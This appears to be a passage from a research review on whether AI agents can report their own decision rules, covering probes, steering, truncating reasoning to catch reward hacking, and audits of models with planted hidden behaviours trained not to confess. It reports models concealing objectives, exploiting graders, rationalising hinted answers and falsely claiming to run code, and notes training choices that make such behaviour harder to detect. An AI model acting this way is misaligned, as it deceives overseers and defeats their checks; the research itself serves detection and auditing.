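A list of weights is not a step-by-step rule. Suppose an agent's purchases fit weights of 100 for rating, 40 for price and 10 for returns, but the agent reports 100, 60 and 50. The two lists have a correlation of 0.99. In our original pair, Kettle A wins on rating and Kettle B wins on price and returns. Under the simple scoring, the actual weights favour Kettle A by 100 to 50, while the reported weights favour Kettle B by 110 to 100. The reported weights are in the right order, but they don't show that rating outweighs price and returns combined.

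*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) reports the closest test of whether models can state a rule they follow. After fine-tuning to label short texts by simple rules, such as "contains the word 'lizard'", GPT-3 applied ten of these rules with over 90% accuracy, even on inputs altered to cause errors. Yet it didn't state the rule correctly in any of 200 attempts. Training it on correct explanations barely helped, and it still never stated seven of the ten rules correctly.

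GPT-4 did much better, correctly stating 72% of the rules it was best at applying. But the prompt contained labelled examples, so GPT-4 could have worked out the rule from them, as a reader could. An agent explaining a single purchase, such as a kettle, has no such examples.

No published experiment appears to have trained a model to follow take-the-best and then asked it to describe its method. The character experiment could test this with only small changes. Each character would check the attributes in its own randomly assigned order and choose based on the first one that differed between the options. The model would then have to report the order and say whether later attributes could ever outweigh an earlier one. The questions already exist, because some researchers have asked people how they choose as well as how much weight they give each attribute.

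Instead of asking for the rule, a buyer could also ask the model, "Would you still buy Kettle A if it cost $450?" Anyone can check the answer by changing the price and running the purchase again. Current models can get even simple questions of this kind wrong. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, added a short misleading statement to a school-level maths problem. The statement changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine out of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. When asked whether the added text would change their answer, both models said no.

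## What do a model's internal activations and partial reasoning reveal?

Researchers can often tell from a model's internal activations what it will choose before it writes any reasoning. The activations can also show that a hint changed the model's answer when its reasoning never mentions the hint. Researchers can also detect an early choice without looking inside the model, by cutting its reasoning short and asking for the answer. But knowing that a model decided early doesn't show which rule it used. To identify the rule, researchers have to change how the model represents one cue, such as a kettle's rating, and see whether the choice changes.

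### How probes and steering work

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word or part of a word. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict one piece of information from these activations. *Steering* means changing the activations along a chosen direction to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Suppose we want to know whether an agent has already settled on a kettle before it starts to reason in writing. We could do the following:

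1. Run the agent on several hundred pairs of kettles, and save its activations at the last word of each prompt.
2. Label each set of activations with the kettle the agent went on to buy.
3. Average the activations that came before purchases of Kettle A, do the same for Kettle B, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction, *v*.
4. Score the activations for new pairs by how far they lie along *v*, and predict Kettle A if the score is above the halfway point.
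5. Add a multiple of *v* to the activations while the agent works, or subtract it, and see whether the agent buys the other kettle.

Steps 1 to 4 build and test the probe, and step 5 is steering. If *h* stands for the original activations and α for the strength of the push, the new activations are

h′ = h + αv

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two. They average (3, 1) before the agent buys Kettle A and (1, 2) before it buys Kettle B, so the difference, *v*, is (2, −1). For a new pair of kettles, the activations are (2.5, 1). To score them, we multiply each number by the matching number in *v* and add the results, which gives 5 − 1 = 4. The two averages score 5 and 0, so 4 is above the halfway point and the probe predicts Kettle A. If we subtract *v* from the activations, they become (0.5, 2) and the score falls to −1. If the agent now buys Kettle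 B, the direction *v* affects its choice.

A probe shows only that a model's activations contain some information, not that the model used it. An agent that always buys the first kettle on the page has still processed the ratings, so a probe could probably recover them from its activations. For *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one answer. In two of the models, a probe at the end of the reasoning recovered the hinted answer more than 86% of the time, and it stayed accurate even when the model had not followed the hint.

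Steering tests whether the model uses the information by changing the model's activations while keeping the prompt the same. A large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model, so researchers compare the effect with that of an equally large change in an unrelated direction.

### Reading a choice before the reasoning

Agents constantly decide whether to call a tool, such as a search function. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to this decision in *Therefore I am. I Think*. They tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks. For some requests a suitable tool was available, and for others the correct response was to answer directly, ask for more information or decline.

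The probe read the activations just before the first word of reasoning. Its AUC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The early prediction matched the decision at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

This doesn't prove that the models had already decided. For many of the requests, none of the available tools is suitable. A probe that detects this would predict the decision well, even if the model had not yet made it.

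The researchers then steered the models towards or away from calling a tool. They report that this flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The table shows the results for the strongest steering, with written reasoning enabled and 100 examples in each case.

| | Qwen3-4B | GLM-Z1-9B |
|---|---|---|
| When2Call, towards a tool | 62% | 21% |
| When2Call, away from a tool | 49% | 11% |
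| BFCL, towards a tool | 53% | 79% |
| BFCL, away from a tool | 26% | 58% |

A push of similar size in a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so general disruption doesn't explain these results.

When steering flipped a decision, the model's reasoning often justified the new decision. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music, but when steered, it reasoned that setting the volume to 100 was the correct action because the volume tool was the one available.

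Two other language models classified how the reasoning had changed. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on the category for 58 of the examples in which the decision flipped to calling a tool. In 53 of these, the reasoning included invented facts or details of the request that supported the call. In the other five, it acknowledged a problem, such as missing information, and then dismissed it. Steering the model away from tools led to hesitation more often. Asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B normally ran a search immediately. When steered, it repeatedly reconsidered whether the city name also needed a state, then asked the user for more details.

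The researchers pushed the activations throughout the prompt and the response, not only before the written reasoning. The flips therefore show that the direction influences the decision, but not that the model had decided before it began reasoning. The effect probably depended partly on the written reasoning, because the strongest push towards a tool on When2Call flipped 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning switched on and only 29% with it off.

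### Where the early prediction is weaker

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran similar tests on five small models with no special training in reasoning. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions, and the probe read their activations just before the reasoning began. The table gives averages over the five models, calculated from the published results.

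| Task | Average AUC of the probe | Change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | +1 point |
| Is the social behaviour acceptable? | 0.996 | 0 points |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 0.910 | +9 points |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.748 | +10 points |

The probe was nearly perfect on the two tasks where written reasoning hardly helped. Cox and colleagues infer that on the logic task, models work out much of the answer as they write. The overall pattern fits this inference only loosely. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning on the logic task, far more than the other models, yet its answers there were also the easiest to predict.

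An answer that a probe can predict may still depend on the model's reasoning. On the sports task, the probe for Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.956, but when the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with three dots, the model changed 52% of the answers it had previously got right. The probe may have detected the model's initial judgment of the sentence, which usually matched the final answer even though the model still needed its reasoning to reach it. Most combinations of model and task depended much less on the reasoning. In 18 of the 20, removing it changed no more than 20% of answers.

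Steering along the probe's direction flipped answers more often than steering in a random direction. Some steered models stated a false premise that supported the new answer. One justified calling a sentence plausible by writing that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others gave correct premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. As in the tool experiment, the steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have partly changed the answer directly. The researchers also tried one reasoning model. They could sometimes predict its answers but had little success changing them.

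Cox and colleagues examined which words the probe's direction made more likely. For anachronisms, these were words such as "impossible" rather than "yes" or "no". A probe that predicts purchases of Kettle A might likewise be detecting a general concept such as "good quality", which the agent could have inferred from the rating, the brand or the page order.

### Detecting a hint that the reasoning doesn't mention

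Researchers can also train a probe to detect whether something influenced an answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin did this for *motivated reasoning*, in which a model follows a hint and then produces reasoning that supports the hinted answer as if it had reached it independently. They labelled reasoning motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, and aligned if it gave that answer both with and without the hint. They then trained probes to tell the two groups apart, using only responses whose reasoning didn't appear to mention the hint.

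They compared the probes with GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the prompt, the full reasoning and the final answer:

- Before the model had written any reasoning, the probe did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the whole text.
- After the reasoning, the probe did better than GPT-5-nano. The advantage was large for Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, and small for Llama-3.1-8B.

The probe did better than GPT-5-nano did by reading the text, but the comparison favoured the probe. The probe learned from thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-5-nano worked from a short description of how the researchers had inserted the hint. Removing the responses that mentioned the hint also removed the ones that were easiest to judge from the text. A larger model might close some of the gap, but it can't find evidence that isn't in the text.

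In practice, a monitor would also have to distinguish motivated reasoning from cases where the model is about to reject the hint. On this harder task, the early probe's AUC was between 0.65 and 0.82, which is too low to rely on when judging a single decision.

How well a probe could detect the hint also depended on where in the reasoning it was applied. In one test on Qwen-3-8B, a probe identified the hinted answer 99% of the time at the start and 95% near the end, but did little better than chance in the middle. Checking only the middle would therefore have missed the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer, but they didn't test whether the features their probes detected caused the behaviour.

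To train these probes, the researchers needed to know what the hint was. Someone would first have to label which purchases the rating caused before training a probe for a learned rule.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Researchers can look for early decisions without access to a model's activations, by interrupting its reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, used this to detect models that exploit a flaw in a test. (They are a different group from the one that studied rock-paper-scissors.) Their method, TRACE, rests on the idea that an exploit usually takes less work than solving the problem. It has four steps:

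1. Save the reasoning that the model wrote for a problem.
2. Cut it off at several points, such as a quarter or half of the way through, and make the model answer immediately.
3. At each point, calculate how often the answer earns the reward.
4. Plot these rates against the share of the reasoning that the model had written, and measure the area under the curve.

Suppose we force a model to answer after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. A model that solves the problem might earn the reward 0%, 0%, 20%, 40% and 100% of the time, so the area under the curve is about 0.28. A model that copies a leaked answer might earn it 20%, 80%, 100%, 100% and 100% of the time, for an area of 0.85. The second model would usually need only the first quarter of its reasoning to earn the reward, even if it wrote as much as the first.

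Wang and colleagues trained small models on maths problems in which the correct answer appeared as the "problem ID", and on coding problems in which the solution was in the prompt. They also tried faulty graders, including one that accepted any negative number. They flagged a response if its area was larger than the model's average area before this training.

One comparison used a single model and a mix of problems with and without leaked answers. It measured detection with the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the exploits and raises few false alarms. In maths, TRACE scored close to 1, and a language model reading the reasoning scored about 0.7. In coding, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the reader scored below 0.1. The readers were Qwen2.5 models released in 2024, so a current model might do better. The exploited flaws were also simpler than most real ones.

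TRACE can also help identify an exploit. When the researchers sorted responses into two groups by their scores and asked a language model to compare them, the model correctly picked out the problem ID. A similar comparison for a shopping agent might show that its fastest decisions all involve kettles with a "top pick" badge. Someone would then have to remove the badges to test whether they mattered.

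### False alarms on easy questions

A model can also answer early because the question is easy. Wang and colleagues warn that their method does not suit questions a model can answer without written reasoning or by guessing from a short list of options. Scores can also rise if training teaches a model to keep writing after it has found the answer.

Models often settle on an answer early, even without an exploit. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3 models answer after every sentence of their reasoning. Averaged over several kinds of task, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of cases. About half of the answers to multiple-choice questions never changed, and answers almost never changed when the models had to select one tool from a list. After last changing its answer, Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 760 more tokens (words or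 parts of words).

Buying one of two kettles resembles these easy tasks. There is no correct answer to reward, so we would have to score the agent by how often its choice when interrupted matched its final one. An agent that guessed when interrupted would score about 0.5. An agent that weighed rating, price and returns as it read the listing would score close to 1, but so would one that looked only at the rating. The score measures how early the agent decided, and an early decision is not a sign of cheating here.

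### An early decision doesn't identify the rule

Probing or steering an agent's activations, or interrupting its reasoning, can show when the agent made its choice, but not what it based the choice on. Three agents could all buy Kettle A, one because it has the higher rating, one because it is listed first, and one because it scores higher on a weighted sum. If each chooses while reading the listing, before writing anything, a probe could predict all three purchases, steering could reverse them, and interrupting the reasoning would not change them.

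To identify the cue, we need a probe for the cue itself, and we have to steer along that probe's direction instead of the direction for the purchase. For ratings, the experiment could go like this:

1. Show the agent many listings in which rating, price, returns and position vary independently. Find the direction that separates listings where Kettle A has the higher rating from those where Kettle B does.
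2. Give the agent the original listing, with Kettle A at 4.7 stars and Kettle B at 4.5. Leave the text alone, but shift the activations to what they would typically be if Kettle B had the higher rating.
3. Check that the change worked. Asked which kettle has the higher rating, the agent should now name Kettle B, and its answers about price and returns should stay the same.
4. Let the agent buy a kettle, and repeat the experiment with equally large changes to price, returns and position, and with random directions.

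If changing the rating switches the purchase and no other change does, the rating caused the choice. The change has to last for the agent's whole response, because the original 4.7 rating is still on the page and the model could otherwise read it again.

The same method could help distinguish take-the-best from a steep weighted sum, since the two can make identical choices. We would shift the agent's internal representation of price while the ratings still differ, and measure the probability that it buys Kettle A. In a weighted sum, price always has some weight, so the probability should change slightly even if the choice stays the same. If the agent uses take-the-best and stops at the rating, the probability shouldn't change.

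For most cues, editing the listing is easier than changing the model's activations. Lowering a rating from 4.7 stars to 4.3 takes a few seconds and also shows whether the rating matters. Changing activations is more useful for cues that are hard to isolate in text, such as a formal tone.

Researchers have already done something similar with simpler cues, such as the number and unit cues in Sasaki and colleagues' study of length comparisons. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a preliminary experiment that shows why each internal signal needs its own test. The researchers asked a model the colour of grass and looked at its *features*, patterns of activation that a separate program had learned to pick out. Two features that seemed to represent "green" were active. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other did not change the answer. The second feature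 was related to the numerical codes that computers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

Similarly, an agent might represent the rating once for summarising the listing and again for choosing a kettle. A researcher who changed only the first representation would wrongly conclude that the rating didn't matter.

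### Turning activations into text

A probe can detect only what someone has trained it to detect. Newer tools are designed to describe activations in words, so that researchers don't need to list cues in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the model being studied. One copy learns to describe a set of activations in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activations from that description. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction.

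Anthropic used this tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions pointed to cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods. This support is necessary because the training rewards a description for being useful to the second copy, not directly for being true or easy to understand.

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) proposes a tool whose output is easier to check. It writes example texts that should strongly activate a direction, rather than a description of the direction. A researcher can run the original model on these texts and measure whether they do. If the tool wrote texts full of five-star reviews for the direction that predicted purchases of Kettle A, the rating would be an obvious cue to test. The researcher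 would still have to find out whether ratings change what the agent buys, because the check confirms only that the texts activate the direction.

Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

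But some of these methods may miss the kind of rule that an agent doesn't state. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed a way to read the concepts a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it writes them. They found that these concepts make up a small part of the model's internal processing, and that a much larger part is automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) adds that Claude is less able to report processing outside this small part. If an agent compares ratings automatically, the word "rating" might never appear in such a readout, even though the comparison decides which kettle it buys.

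## How well do detection methods work when the hidden behaviour is known?

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in 56 models and had an automated investigator look for them. With its best tool, the investigator found the behaviour 58% of the time. For models that had learned the behaviour from examples, as an agent might learn a rule for buying kettles, the figure was about 31%. Most of the behaviours were conspicuous traits such as flattery, so a less noticeable rule, such as "rating first, then price", could be even harder to find.

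### Why researchers plant behaviours

If a method indicates that a shopping agent chooses products by rating, researchers can't check the result against a known rule, because nobody wrote the agent's rule. They therefore train a known behaviour into a model and test whether a method can find it. They call these models *model organisms*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

In a 2025 exercise, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in a reward model, the automated grader that replaces human ratings during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams searched for the hidden objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated investigator instead of human teams, because people aren't always available and can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer.

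### Fifty-six models and one investigator

AuditBench has 14 behaviours, each planted in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Every model was then trained not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The weaker method taught the model to imitate answers that revealed nothing, and the stronger one also penalised confessions.

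The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. The investigator made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. The table shows some of the results.

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Text completion | Has the model continue a text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
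| User sampling | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Fixes the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Petri | Supplies records of test conversations run by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second model to write 20 or 100 prompts at a time. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the tools did no better than ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the simpler form of text completion, the investigator never used it.

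Some tools made detection worse. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to misconduct they hadn't committed, and the investigator followed these false leads. Tools that read or changed activations helped on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered success by about 4 percentage points.

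Allowing ten guesses is generous, because an auditor who didn't already know the hidden behaviour would still have to work out which guess, if any, was right.

### Why demonstrations are harder to detect

Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest models to audit, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The average was 22.2% for the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession. On these models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

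The difference between document-trained and demonstration-trained models is clearest with text completion, which succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of runs with the two document-trained groups. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so its average for the demonstration-trained models must have been about 31%.

A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour has learned to write descriptions of that behaviour, and text completion can prompt it to write another. Training only on demonstrations teaches a model a behaviour, such as flattering people, without teaching it any text that describes that behaviour.

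Like the demonstrations, purchase records show what the buyer chose without describing the rule. They may reveal even less, because most ordinary purchases fit several rules at once, while Sheshadri and colleagues designed their conversations to bring out each behaviour clearly.

### Training a model to report its behaviour

Developers can also train models to describe what they have learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a single add-on across hundreds of models with known behaviours, so that each model would describe its own behaviour when asked. With this add-on, the AuditBench investigator succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best tool. (A later method, from Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, raised the rate at which a similar add-on named the hidden behaviour by 4.7 points.)

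The add-on's lead is uncertain. Sheshadri and colleagues found an error in some of their training data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. Their figure for text completion is now 58.0%, so the two tools may be about equally good.

Shenoy and colleagues also applied the add-on to a copy of the model from the 2025 exercise. The model reported 16 of its 52 behaviours with the add-on, including one it had developed without direct training, compared with only 2 without the add-on. Even with the add-on, it never stated the objective behind these behaviours. A shopping agent could likewise list its cues without stating its rule.

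The add-on also gave false alarms, reporting deliberate underperformance in 15.8% of responses from models that had no such behaviour.

### Bringing out a behaviour with a little training

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test for a suspected behaviour by trying to teach it. If a model already has the behaviour but shows it only in certain situations, it should need less training to show it everywhere. The method has four steps:

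1. Write a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour.
2. Fine-tune the model on them, but let the training change only a random share of the parameters, such as 5% or 10%.
3. Measure how strongly the model now shows the behaviour, and divide this by its score after the same training with every parameter free to change.
4. Repeat the test with a model or a behaviour that nobody suspects, and compare the results.

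If the share of parameters is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters, its score for this behaviour was 0.64 times its score with full training. The ratio was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier large search had found in this model.

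They then tested seven AuditBench models built on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. These models had learned from demonstrations and had received the stronger training against confession. The method distinguished all seven from the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly when 10–20% of the add-on's parameters could change. The examples only had to resemble the planted behaviour. For a model that defends the dignity of objects, the examples contained demands that laptops being sent for recycling be treated with respect.

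This result on the hardest kind of AuditBench model is promising, but the method, like the automated search for unstated factors, requires someone to suspect the behaviour first. Kane and colleagues also didn't measure how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm, or compare it with other tools in a realistic audit.

This method might not work well on our kettle agent. Most shopping models already favour higher-rated products, so an ordinary model would probably learn "buy the higher-rated kettle" just as quickly. The examples would need to show more distinctive behaviour, such as buying the higher-rated kettle even when it costs ten times as much.

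### When the answer key is wrong

Before running this test, Kane and colleagues checked whether 13 of the AuditBench models clearly showed their documented behaviour. By criteria they had set in advance, a model had to show the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the 95% confidence interval for its increase over the original Qwen3-14B's rate had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points.

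Only seven passed. The six that failed included the models trained to flatter users, defer to their mistakes, promote themselves and favour Russia's interests.

The answer key for a model trained to have a hidden behaviour may be misleading if the training had little effect. For example, if a model trained to favour Russia rarely does so, an investigator that reports no such loyalty describes the model's behaviour quite accurately but gets no credit. A tool that picks up traces of the training data could get credit for naming a loyalty that hardly affects the model's answers.

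The check doesn't discredit the main AuditBench results, which come from the larger Llama models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that each of these models showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the untrained model did, though this is a weaker requirement than a 20-point margin. Some behaviours, such as flattery and deference, are also hard to plant distinctly because ordinary models already show them. A preference for high ratings would pose the same difficulty.

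The seven successes of limited-parameter fine-tuning therefore come from models whose behaviour was already obvious with the right prompts. We don't know how well the method would work on the other six.

### The training method affects the score

A hidden behaviour can be much easier to detect in one model than in another that shows it equally often. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They adjusted the training so that different versions showed each quirk at similar rates, but tools that read or steer activations still did far better on some versions than on others.

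Quirks were often harder to detect when they were mixed into the developer's normal training data instead of added in a separate round of fine-tuning at the end. They were generally much harder to detect when the model had learned them by imitating another model's outputs. An agent could easily acquire an unstated rule either way, so tests on ordinary planted behaviours may make the tools look better than they are.

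*Believe It or Not* (2025) found that simply asking models whether they held any "surprising beliefs" was an effective way to uncover planted facts, because of quirks in the training documents. Training a model on purchases instead of documents would not introduce these quirks.

Poor training can also hide a behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 of the models that Zhong and colleagues had trained to follow decision trees. The models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", and one gave no reason when asked to explain its decision. The models' general chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's.

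When Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained the models by a gentler method, much of this damage disappeared. One tool, which translates activations into likely next words, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a tool can fail because the test model is damaged.

### Tests of quiet rules

A hidden loyalty may appear in only a few conversations, but it looks wrong once someone notices it. An agent that chooses kettles by rating does so in every purchase, and each purchase looks reasonable, so a researcher has plenty of choices to analyse but no strange response to follow up. The AuditBench investigator sometimes missed even a conspicuous trait. When summaries of one model's conversations described its growing enthusiasm, the investigator mistook this for flattery.

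A few researchers have planted less obvious rules in models. The closest thing to a benchmark for such rules is the set of decision trees by Zhong and colleagues. Each model follows a tree to decide something like whether to buy a car. The tree uses facts chosen at random from a set of ten, so no one can guess it from common sense. Zhong and colleagues also vary whether the model's explanations are accurate, missing or misleading. But these models judge one case at a time, so the benchmark doesn't test how an agent compares two products.

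Shenoy and colleagues trained 98 models on simple heuristics, such as always buying the cheapest home. They had another model remove any mention of the heuristic from the example answers while keeping the choices and the other reasoning. The trained models are very similar to our kettle agent. But they were used mainly to train the add-on, and the grading was lenient. Shenoy and colleagues told the grader to accept "I have issues with response length" as a match for giving very long responses. By that standard, "price affects which home I choose" might pass for "I always buy the cheapest home", although it leaves out whether the model prefers lower or higher prices.

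Plunkett and colleagues planted random attribute weights, but used them to test only self-report.

Wang, Bau and Wallace planted three shortcuts in a model that answers medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, treating young patients more aggressively, and giving Asian patients lower doses. They trained the model only on which answer to choose, and it wrote its own reasoning. An automated auditor then examined 163 versions of the model, starting with ten answers that showed the shortcut.

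The auditor did best on race and worst on age. Without access to activations, it tended to do worse when the model's reasoning mentioned the shortcut less often, with a correlation of 0.79 between its success and the frequency of mentions. Because there were only three shortcuts, other differences between them could explain part of this correlation.

### A benchmark for decision rules

No published benchmark appears to plant different rules for combining the same cues and test whether a tool can tell them apart. One could work like this:

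1. Train copies of a model on choices made by take-the-best, tallying or a weighted sum. Vary the order and weights of the cues at random, because the original model may already put ratings first.
2. Mix these choices into ordinary training data, and include no description of the rule.
3. Use diagnostic items to confirm that each model follows its rule, and discard those that don't.
4. Let the models explain their choices freely, and record the verbalization rate for each cue.
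5. Ask each tool for a complete rule, and score its predictions on new diagnostic items.
6. Run the tools on copies with no planted rule, and count the false alarms.

The fifth step uses diagnostic items because a wrong rule can score well on ordinary choices. For example, if a model follows take-the-best but a tool reports our weighted sum, that wrong rule would still predict four of the model's five choices in the earlier table of kettle pairs.
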